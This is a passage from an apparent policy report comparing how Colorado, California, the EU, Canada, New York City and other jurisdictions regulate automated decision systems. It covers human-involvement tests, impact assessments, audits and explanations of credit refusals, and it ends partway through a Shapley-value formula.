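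The state's Department of Law had to choose between these readings in its rules, and in August it proposed two alternative standards. Each presumed material influence in certain circumstances and let a company rebut the presumption. Byte Back (2026) judged that companies could avoid coverage more easily under the second. The draft (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) also gives examples of systems that are covered even though people take part in the decision. In one, two human reviewers check a tool's recommendation not to promote a software developer, and the employer still has to explain the tool's role.

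The October draft moved closer to California's standard but kept a rebuttable presumption, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). If a decision-maker sees a score, ranking or recommendation and the decision matches it, the tool is presumed to have influenced the decision. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a promotion tool that scores candidates. Even if the manager interviews every candidate and reads their files, the employer would have to prove that the manager judged independently.

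The department adopted its final rules on 19 November, and they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection (National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026)). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI, the developer that sued, has 28 days after the rules were adopted to ask the court to block the act. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

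Colorado's law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It doesn't list parole. Exceptions remove a good deal of this coverage. The law exempts medical devices under the FDA's supervision and, except as employers, most hospitals and other health bodies. Insurers that follow the state's separate insurance rules automatically comply. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the department's view that the act doesn't apply to state and local governments, which presumably leaves only private companies covered in the domain of government services.

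The act also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review, an exception that matters more as language models improve. A mistake or omission in their output can still affect the decision, as with Britain's probation summaries. The act excludes a general chatbot too, if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use.

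### Listed uses

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, whether a system is high-risk generally depends on its purpose, regardless of what the people around it do. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include choosing students and marking their work, recruiting and managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, pricing life and health insurance, and handling asylum claims. The list also includes assessing the risk that a person will reoffend, and the act's definition of law enforcement includes authorities that carry out sentences. A Catalan prison's risk scores are therefore the kind of use the annex covers, whereas neither American state's rules cover parole boards.

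The human role comes back in through Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system has to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result
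- do preparatory work for an assessment.

These exemptions do not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health or behaviour. Almost every credit or reoffending score does this, so the exemptions mainly help developers of tools that sort documents or tidy up text. A developer that relies on an exemption has to write down why the system qualifies and register it in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified registration but still requires it, and authorities can still ask for the developer's written assessment.

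The act also bans some uses outright. An authority may not use software to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, though it may use software to support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The act also prohibits harmful social scoring and most uses of emotion recognition at work and in schools. The 2026 regulation added bans on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The regulation did not postpone the existing bans (Steptoe, 2026).

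The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and national authorities as the reasons. Until December 2027, a European who objects to a credit score has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

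The delay also exempts some systems for longer. A developer that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives developers a reason to release products before December 2027 and leave their designs unchanged. The 2024 act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

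The EU AI Act covers only AI, so it excludes systems that merely apply rules written by people, such as an income limit for a benefit. The GDPR still covers a refusal that such a system issues by itself. The exclusion follows from the act's purpose, but rigid rules can harm an applicant as much as a learned model can.

### Other countries

**United Kingdom.** The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules that Britain had inherited from the EU. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, which is much like the EU test. But organisations no longer need consent, a contract or a specific law to make such decisions. They can rely on most ordinary grounds for using personal data if they offer safeguards, including human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The changes took effect in February 2026.

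Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, enforceable since July 2021, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or substantial effects. It applies only if the decision is based on processing intended to build a profile of the person, for example of their creditworthiness or performance at work. It may therefore not cover software that just checks an income limit.

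South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classifies AI systems as "high-impact" if they could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including health care, hiring and loan assessment. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Since 2024, the country's data protection law has also let people refuse certain fully automated decisions.

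**China.** Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires all automated decision-making to be transparent and fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone, that person can also demand an explanation and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

India's 2023 data protection act gives people no general right against automated decisions. Rules for AI in the courts are still a draft, although individual courts have acted on their own. The Kerala High Court's 2025 policy forbids judges in the state's lower courts from using AI to reach findings or decide a case, even if they check its output carefully.

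### The clerk who nearly always agrees

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A machine-learning model scores each one and recommends approval or refusal, and a clerk confirms or changes the recommendation. The clerk changes 50 recommendations, so the final decision matches the model's recommendation 99.5% of the time.

As with the Catalan prison staff, that figure doesn't show how the clerk works. A clerk might click through the list without opening a file, or might read every file. Or the software might only summarise each file, and the clerk would decide without a score.

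| Test | Clerk clicks through | Clerk studies each file | Software only summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Probably outside for the bank's own score; unclear for an outside agency's | Outside |
| California's test | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| Colorado, October draft rules | Covered | Presumed covered; the bank can try to rebut this | Outside |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Covered | Covered | Probably outside, unless it profiles applicants |

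The California row covers only the test for human involvement, because the data in a bank's loan files may be exempt anyway. The laws differ most in the middle column. If the clerk is careful, California's rules don't cover the system, but the bank still has something to prove in Colorado. The clerk's care makes no difference under the AI Act, because assessing creditworthiness is a listed use and involves profiling.

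On paper, a careless clerk looks the same as a careful one, because both have the job title, the training certificate and a button marked "change". But for 10,000 files a month, spending thirty seconds on each takes about 83 hours of work, roughly half of one full-time post, while spending ten minutes on each takes about 1,667 hours, or ten posts. A bank that only wants to stay outside the law's scope therefore has a strong reason to choose the quicker review. The EU's data protection authorities warned in their 2018 guidance that an organisation can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and California's three conditions have the same aim.

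These safeguards work only if somebody discovers what the clerk does. If a bank has classified its system as outside a law's scope, that law doesn't require it to tell applicants about the system. Refused applicants have no particular reason to suspect that the clerk read nothing, so they are unlikely to complain, and the regulator is unlikely to investigate. The AI Act reduces this problem with its register of exempted systems. Colorado's act has no such register, and its record-keeping duty applies to systems that the act covers.

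### How wide the scope should be

Businesses mainly object to cost and uncertainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that Colorado had not estimated what its rules would cost. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise isn't binding and that the department had not defined the phrase. This complaint is fair whatever one thinks of the law's scope, because companies can't plan around how an official might use discretion.

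A wide test can also catch software that makes no decisions about individuals. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, gives the example of a system that predicts a shift will need 40 workers but doesn't choose them. Colorado's definition could cover this system because the forecast limits the manager's options, and "constraining" is one of the verbs in the definition. CCIA also wanted the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools are outside the act if a person keeps full authority over the decision. The forecasting example is convincing, since the system evaluates no individual. The presumption is much riskier, because a clerk who uses the tool carelessly still has full authority over the decision.

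Colorado's presumption is based on a person's agreement with the tool, so it will catch good tools more often than bad ones, because a careful person agrees more often with a more accurate tool. At the October hearing, some speakers wanted the test to depend on whether people relied on the tool, while others supported the presumption, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Reliance is the better test, but it is hard to prove, and only the company has records of how long its staff spent on each file and what they opened. That is a good reason to make the company prove that its staff decided independently, even though careful employers will have to keep evidence they would rather not collect.

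The argument for broad scope is that software can strongly influence decisions that people still make. Spanish courts usually rely on the prison risk score when they cite it, and Catalan staff rarely depart from the score they use. A law limited to decisions with no real human involvement would not cover most of the systems that affect people's liberty, health and money, including those whose errors fall mainly on one group. The people affected also can't see how much a human was involved, so an applicant who is refused a loan doesn't know whether a clerk spent ten minutes on the file.

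A narrow test gives companies a reason to put a competent person in charge, if regulators can tell a real review from a nominal one. But putting a person in charge doesn't always improve decisions, as the research on bail judges showed. A lender that adds human judgment only to fall outside the law may make less accurate and less consistent decisions, and it would owe applicants fewer explanations for them.

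Regulators' limited resources are one reason to make the law narrower. Colorado's act gives the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is too little staff time to examine thousands of minor uses of AI. People will also soon stop reading notices if they receive one about every piece of software.

Much of the disagreement about scope comes from treating it as a single choice, when different duties can cover different decisions. Telling applicants that a bank used a model costs almost nothing once the bank has written the notice, so this duty can reasonably apply to every score or recommendation that an employee sees. A full assessment or an individual review costs far more, which is a reason to require it for fewer decisions. China's law already divides its duties this way. Colorado's 2024 act attached expensive duties to a very low threshold,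 and the state repealed it before anyone had to comply. For the expensive duties, a list of uses is harder to evade than a test of human involvement, because a bank can hire a clerk to approve the model's outputs but can't easily disguise what its credit model is used for. However, legislators have to keep the list up to date, and the law won't cover a harmful use that nobody anticipated until they add it.

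## Assessment, testing and audit

Laws on automated decisions often require an organisation to assess a system before using it on people. These assessments tend to begin after someone has decided to build or buy a predictive tool, so they can easily leave out the question of whether to use prediction at all.

### Whether to predict at all

Wang and colleagues object to predictive optimization as a category. They use the term for software that predicts something about a person's future using machine learning, where an organisation bases a decision about that person on the prediction. The category includes a parole score learned from past releases. It excludes an income limit, because people wrote it, and a model that copies teachers' marks, because the model predicts no future event.

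Developers usually promise that such tools are accurate, fair and cheap to run. Wang and colleagues list seven faults that undermine these promises. Four have come up already: a good prediction may not point to a good action, the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters, the people scored may differ from those in the data, and groups with different base rates suffer different errors. The other three are that human lives are hard to predict, that people change their behaviour to get a better score, and that a proper appeals process uses up the staff time the tool was meant to save. For example, a proposed American score for allocating kidneys could have changed patients' behaviour. It would have favoured those expected to live longest after a transplant, so someone whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting one. That would have given patients with kidney disease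 less reason to protect their remaining kidney function, which was one reason the proposal was rejected.

Wang and colleagues examined eight systems, including COMPAS and Upstart's lending model, and found at least partial evidence in all eight of each fault they checked for. They conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that a developer or deployer should have to answer 27 questions before using it, so that critics don't have to prove harm afterwards.

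The evidence is uneven. For a life insurance tool, it was only partial or circumstantial on all seven points, and Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to companies' secrecy. A bigger difficulty is that officials who decide without software have most of the same faults. A judge's experience, for instance, is also unrepresentative. Recht discusses this kind of criticism alongside a century of comparisons that favour statistical prediction.

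In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) try to value good algorithms by dividing a policy's benefit to the public by its net cost to the government. For New York's pretrial release tool, they assume that 1,000 fewer people a year would go to jail. An average stay lasts 115 days at about $1,500 a day, but most of that cost is fixed, so they count only a fifth of it, or $34,500 per person. The city would save $34.5 million a year, more than the tool cost, and the defendants would benefit too.

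The figure of 1,000 is a guess about how judges would respond, and the formal evaluation was unfinished. Ludwig and colleagues also considered only carefully built algorithms, and recommend more research rather than immediate expansion. Wang and colleagues are worried about the tools that agencies buy, so both papers could be right. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 field experiment in college admissions, found no sign that arbitrary modelling choices were determining applicants' outcomes. This answers only one narrow part of the criticism.

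Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm, so the comparison with alternatives is decisive. The alternatives they suggest are simple written rules, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or enough funding that nobody has to ration the service. A lottery might suit university places, but it would be a poor way to set bail. Their case for putting the burden of proof on developers is stronger than their case for presuming illegitimacy, because developers hold the data. But developers should only have to show that their tools beat the realistic alternatives, since every way of making decisions has at least one of the seven faults.

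### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14, to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time. It then labelled the pupil's risk of dropping out low, moderate or high. School counsellors used the labels to decide whom to help first.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils who had received a risk score in grade 8. The system was good at sorting pupils by risk. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

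To find out whether a high-risk label helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off. Usually, a pupil with an estimated 75.4% chance of graduating got the high-risk label and one with 75.6% got the moderate label. Two such pupils are otherwise almost the same, so the label would explain a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6. The data are therefore consistent with a slight harm, no effect or a large benefit.

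This doesn't show that the warnings failed. A five-point gain would be about as large as the gap in graduation rates between a below-average school and a very good one. The method measures only the effect near the cut-off, so the effect on pupils at much higher risk may have been larger or smaller. But after nearly a decade of accurate predictions, nobody could tell whether they had helped. One possible reason no clear benefit appeared is that schools lacked the guidance or money to do much about a warning. The state recommended that they start with high-risk pupils but didn't require it.

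The scores also ranked some pupils in the wrong order. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 35% and non-white pupils around 60%. The scores were more accurate for non-white pupils, but a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached those pupils after white pupils who were no more likely to drop out.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin didn't need individual scores to direct help. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and choosing pupils using only facts about their schools and districts would have worked just as well. In an interview with The Markup (2023), Perdomo said this approach would also make it clearer what to do, and a state can send money and training to a struggling school more easily than it can act on thousands of separate percentages. The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin's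 districts are, and the researchers caution against applying it to places like New York City.

A deployer should also consider whether better prediction is the best use of its money. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares the benefit of improving predictions with the benefit of serving more people. If a college has 100 tutoring places and 1,000 struggling students, a better model can only change who gets them, while the money spent on improving the model might pay for 50 more places.

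### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The official responsible for the programme completes it at the start of design and again before launch, then publishes the final result. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the federal police have all used the assessment.

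The current version, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. Suppose a department plans to use software that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit, and its answers produce these hypothetical scores:

| Risk area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 13 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
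| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people | 32 | 52 |
| Data | 32 | 55 |
| **Total** | **96** | **169** |

The total of 96 is 57% of the maximum. Level I runs up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75% and level IV up to 100%, so this system is at level III. But if the department scores at least 80% on the questions about precautions, which means 62 points out of 77, it can take 15% off its risk score. That reduces the score to 81.6, which is 48% of the maximum, and puts the system at level II.

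Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a level II system needed a published expert review and a plain-language notice, but it could make decisions without a person. At level III, a person had to make the final decision, staff had to complete training and the head of the department had to approve the system. A level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The level still affects how much expert review and human involvement a system needs. In this example, one point for precautions, 62 instead of 61, could therefore determine whether a person has to make the final decision about an applicant.

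The weights are also open to question. A system that scored the maximum for its impact on people and the type of decision, but zero in the other areas, would get 60 points, or 36%, which is only level II. The instructions tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question, so a system looks safer when they know less about its risks. Even so, publication lets outsiders challenge the answers, and the assessment gives officials a reason to ask about data and appeals while they can still change the design.

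### The EU's checks before use

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system has most of the duties. For listed uses such as credit and recruitment, these duties start in December 2027. The developer has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and basic rights, including those from likely misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It has to test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. Its data must be relevant, as complete and free of errors as possible, and representative enough of the places where deployers will use the system and the people there.

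The developer records all this in a technical file, along with its design choices and the system's known limits, and keeps the file for ten years. For most listed uses, it then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. A regulator can demand the file later, but no outsider has to examine a credit model before a bank starts using it. Many medical devices need an outside check because medical device law already requires one.

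Some deployers also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the result to the regulator but doesn't need the regulator's approval, and the assessment has no score or pass mark.

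An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do this assessment, even though recruitment software is high-risk. That seems hard to justify, since the developer can't know how a particular employer will use a ranking. Public authorities must put a summary of their assessments in the EU database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section.

### California and the US government

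From 2026, California businesses covered by the state's privacy rules must assess the risks before they start using automated technology for significant decisions. They have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before then. The business must record its specific purpose, the personal data involved, the system's logic and limits, the expected benefits, the possible harms and its safeguards. It must also name the people who approved the assessment.

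The stated goal is to restrict or stop a use whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits, but the business itself judges whether they do. From April 2028, it must send the regulator a summary and a senior manager's formal statement that it carried out the assessment. The regulator can ask for the full document, which the business must provide within 30 days. This gives the business some reason to be honest in it, since the regulator might read it after a complaint. The public sees none of this material, so an applicant can't use it to decide whether to complain.

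Federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, such as a medical diagnosis or a ruling on benefits. Before using such a system, the agency must test it in realistic conditions and assess its purpose, data, costs and likely effects. Someone who didn't build the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal.

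Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The memorandum doesn't cover states, so it doesn't affect Louisiana's parole law. An agency could also claim that a system's output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision because its staff considered other things.

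### Public registers

People need to know that a system exists before they can ask about its assessment, and they can find this out from a register. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first well-known registers in 2020. The Dutch national register now describes more than 1,000 algorithms, and American agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, with more than 400 systems. An entry typically gives the system's purpose, its owner, the data it uses and the role of staff.

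Registers depend on officials to add their own systems. British government departments have had to publish records of their systems since 2024, but by January 2025 there were only 33 records in total. Nobody outside government knows how many there should have been. An auditor could check for missing entries by comparing the register with departments' software contracts, and a government could refuse to pay for unregistered systems.

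### What a sound test looks like

Documentation can be complete and still rest on poor evidence. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for an organisation to discuss, before building anything, about whether a tool measures what its users think it does. Once a model exists, the deployer should set the measures, the threshold and the minimum acceptable result before seeing any test results. Otherwise it can choose whichever measure makes the tool look good.

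A risk score should be tested on local records from the place where it will be used. The Public Safety Assessment drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the rate of violent reoffending in some places that use it is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. A score that meant a 10% risk in the original data might mean about 1% there, so a threshold that looked reasonable nationally would lead to far too much detention.

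The test cases should also be more recent than the cases used to build the model, because the deployer will use it on later cases. An early evaluation of Wisconsin's system suggested that it would give a pupil who graduated a better score than one who didn't 86% of the time. For later pupils, the figure was 80%. Testers also need to know how people were treated in the past. One hospital model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted, because doctors tended to send them to intensive care. If a hospital used that model to decide who needed less attention, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept them well.

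Test results for each group are reliable only if they are based on enough cases. If 50 people in a group have the outcome and the system misses 20, the false negative rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 26% to 54%. With 1,000 such people and the same rate, it would run from about 37% to 43%. A small town or hospital may never have enough cases to detect a serious gap between groups, and would need to combine its records with those of similar towns or hospitals.

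The next step is a silent trial, in which the system produces scores but staff don't see them. A hospital can do this with sepsis alerts. The trial can reveal missing data, late scores and too many false alarms without affecting anyone, but it can't show whether the system helps, because nobody acts on the scores. To find that out, Raji and colleagues favour randomly choosing which cases or officials get a score, then comparing the decisions and what happens to people afterwards. This takes longer, and the outcome of a loan or a school career may be years away, but Wisconsin could have learned much more by introducing its warnings this way.

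### What an outside auditor needs

Different kinds of access let an auditor find different faults:

| Access | What an auditor can find |
|---|---|
| Submitting test cases | Whether changing only race, age or wording changes the result |
| Individual scores, decisions and later outcomes, with each person's group | Error rates, calibration and a badly chosen outcome |
| The model, code and training data | Why errors occur, and whether the tested version is the one in use |
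| Design records and contracts | Who chose the outcome and the threshold, and why |
| Staff and case files | How people use the score in practice |

The second row is often the most valuable. The researchers who found racial bias in American hospital software used the hospital's scores and health records, and didn't need the code. Patients would have learned much less from the code alone, because the program did what its developer had designed it to do.

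Companies that worry about trade secrets and personal data can have an auditor work on their premises under a confidentiality agreement. Deployers should agree on the auditor's access before they buy a system. Canada's 2023 directive required departments to keep the right to test proprietary systems for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts examine them. The auditor also has to choose which records to examine, because the company could leave out the worst ones. An auditor who depends on the company for future work may not ask for those records.

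### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. If an employer uses a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion, an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the audit online. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

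The law doesn't limit how unequal these rates may be, so an employer can post very unequal rates and keep using the tool. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good workers, or whether it treats older or disabled applicants fairly.

In early 2024, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit summaries from only 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some had no hiring tool to audit, and others could decide that theirs didn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. An employer whose audit went badly has a good reason to decide this, so the posted results are probably better than those of all audits combined.

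The state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that many employers broke the law. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right department. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

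### The cost argument

Colorado's 2026 act replaced compulsory assessments with what the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a disclosure-based approach. Opponents argued that the old rules would burden small firms and slow new products, even though discrimination was already illegal. New York's experience also supports their case, because an assessment that nobody checks can cost money without protecting anyone.

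The burden of assessment varies greatly with an organization's size. A $20,000 assessment would cost a bank with 100,000 loan applications a year 20 cents per application, but it would cost a firm that screens 200 job applicants $100 per applicant. If 500 small firms buy the same product and each writes its own account of how the model works, most of that work is needless duplication.

But if the assessment is dropped, more of the harm from a bad system falls on people who are wrongly refused and who can't see the pattern in thousands of other decisions. An applicant can learn from disclosure that software was involved, but not that the developer chose the wrong outcome or that the model works badly for one group. Discrimination law doesn't reliably fill this gap, since it can also discourage a company from looking for such faults.

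A state could cut the cost without giving up the testing. The developer could test the product once and share the results with every buyer. Large deployers, and those making the most serious decisions, could then test it on their own records, and small firms could pool theirs. This would still cost more than a notice, and it would need a regulator with enough staff to read some of the results.

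## Notices and explanations

When a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, the law may require it to tell the applicant that it used software, to give reasons for the refusal, or to provide enough information to contest it. "We use automated systems to assess applications" is a notice that gives no reasons. "Your card balances are too high" is a reason, but if the balances belong to someone else with the same name, the applicant needs to know which figures the bank used and where they came from to contest the refusal.

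A notice matters mainly because people can't use their other rights without it. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority reported on 29 debt collection agencies. According to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), agencies were using algorithms to search the internet for information about debtors, including their social media activity, and to estimate the chance of collecting each debt. They made some decisions with no human involvement. The authority told the industry to explain clearly to debtors how it uses algorithms. Without that explanation, someone who receives a demand for payment would have no reason to suspect that software had searched their social media.

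### Reasons for a credit refusal

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before machine learning was common in lending. They normally must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Regulation B requires them to give the specific, principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials*, 2023). A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or mention that it used a model. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, a separate law requires the lender to name the credit bureau, so the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes.

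The CFPB issued guidance on how this duty applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not excuse vague reasons by saying their model was too complicated to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) warned them not to choose the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

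The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it argued that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, but said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message as the 2022 circular, but this may be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn circular.

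The withdrawal didn't change the duty, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. A lender with an opaque model must still give a refused applicant specific and accurate reasons. However, the CFPB also announced it was reducing its enforcement to what the law requires, so a lender that gives poor reasons is less likely to get caught.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

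In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. CK asked the agency how it had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again.

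The CJEU decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions. Lawyers had disagreed about this for years. Even if its system is complicated, the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, clearly enough for the person to understand which data it used and to challenge the result.

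An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of other people's scores so that CK could check the calculation. The CJEU instead held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a proper explanation, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. For a credit score, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

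A simple explanation is more useful to most people than a page of formulas, but harder to check. The one CK received didn't match the result, and the CJEU held that the agency had to explain the discrepancy. Still, an applicant who receives a plausible but false explanation may never notice the error.

### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right covers solely automated decisions, including some scores that other companies rely on heavily, as in the SCHUFA case. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in that it also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to most of the act's listed high-risk uses if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it has harmed their health, safety or basic rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

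A bank whose clerk reviews every loan refusal may owe an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act even when it owes none under the GDPR. But the bank could perhaps comply by writing that a credit score contributed and that high debts were the main concern, without explaining how the model produced the score. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) notes that scholars also doubt whether the right will work in practice, because complex models are hard to explain in plain words. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, so Article 86 will probably have little effect on the uses the Act lists as high-risk before December 2027.

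Colorado's new law requires a company to tell people that it uses a covered system. If the system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company has 30 days to send that person a second notice. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the company must use this notice to describe the decision and the system's role in it, explain the person's rights, and tell them how to get more information about the system and its inputs. Applicants for jobs and housing will get some of the information that rejected loan applicants already receive, but they will have to ask for much of the detail.

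### Explaining one refusal

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four inputs and approves those with at least 600 points. One input is card use, the share of a credit card limit that the applicant has already borrowed. An applicant who scores 572 is refused. To find the reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points on each input with those of a reference applicant and lists the inputs on which the applicant lost the most points.

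| Input | Applicant | Average of those just approved | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 190 | 200 | 10 | 240 | 50 |
| Card use | 80 | 120 | 40 | 125 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 140 | 145 | 5 | 165 | 25 |
| Recent applications | 162 | 140 | −22 | 145 | −17 |
| **Total** | **572** | **605** | **33** | **675** | **103** |

A lender that compares a rejected applicant with people who were only just approved might find that the main problem is card use, while a lender that compares the same person with all applicants might find that it is late payments. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts either comparison, so the two lenders could use the same score and truthfully give different main reasons.

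Subtraction works here because each input adds its own points. In many machine-learned models, the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose the lender switches to such a model, which also gives the applicant 572. This time, the reference applicant has low card use and no late payments, but is otherwise identical:

| Record | Score |
|---|---|
| Low card use, no late payment (reference) | 632 |
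| High card use, no late payment | 622 |
| Low card use, late payment | 602 |
| High card use, late payment (applicant) | 572 |

High card use costs 10 points if there is no late payment, but 30 points if there is one. Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, deal with this by averaging. The lender starts with the reference record and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when its turn comes. With *n* inputs:

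Shapley value of input *i* = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of (score just after switching *i* − score just before)

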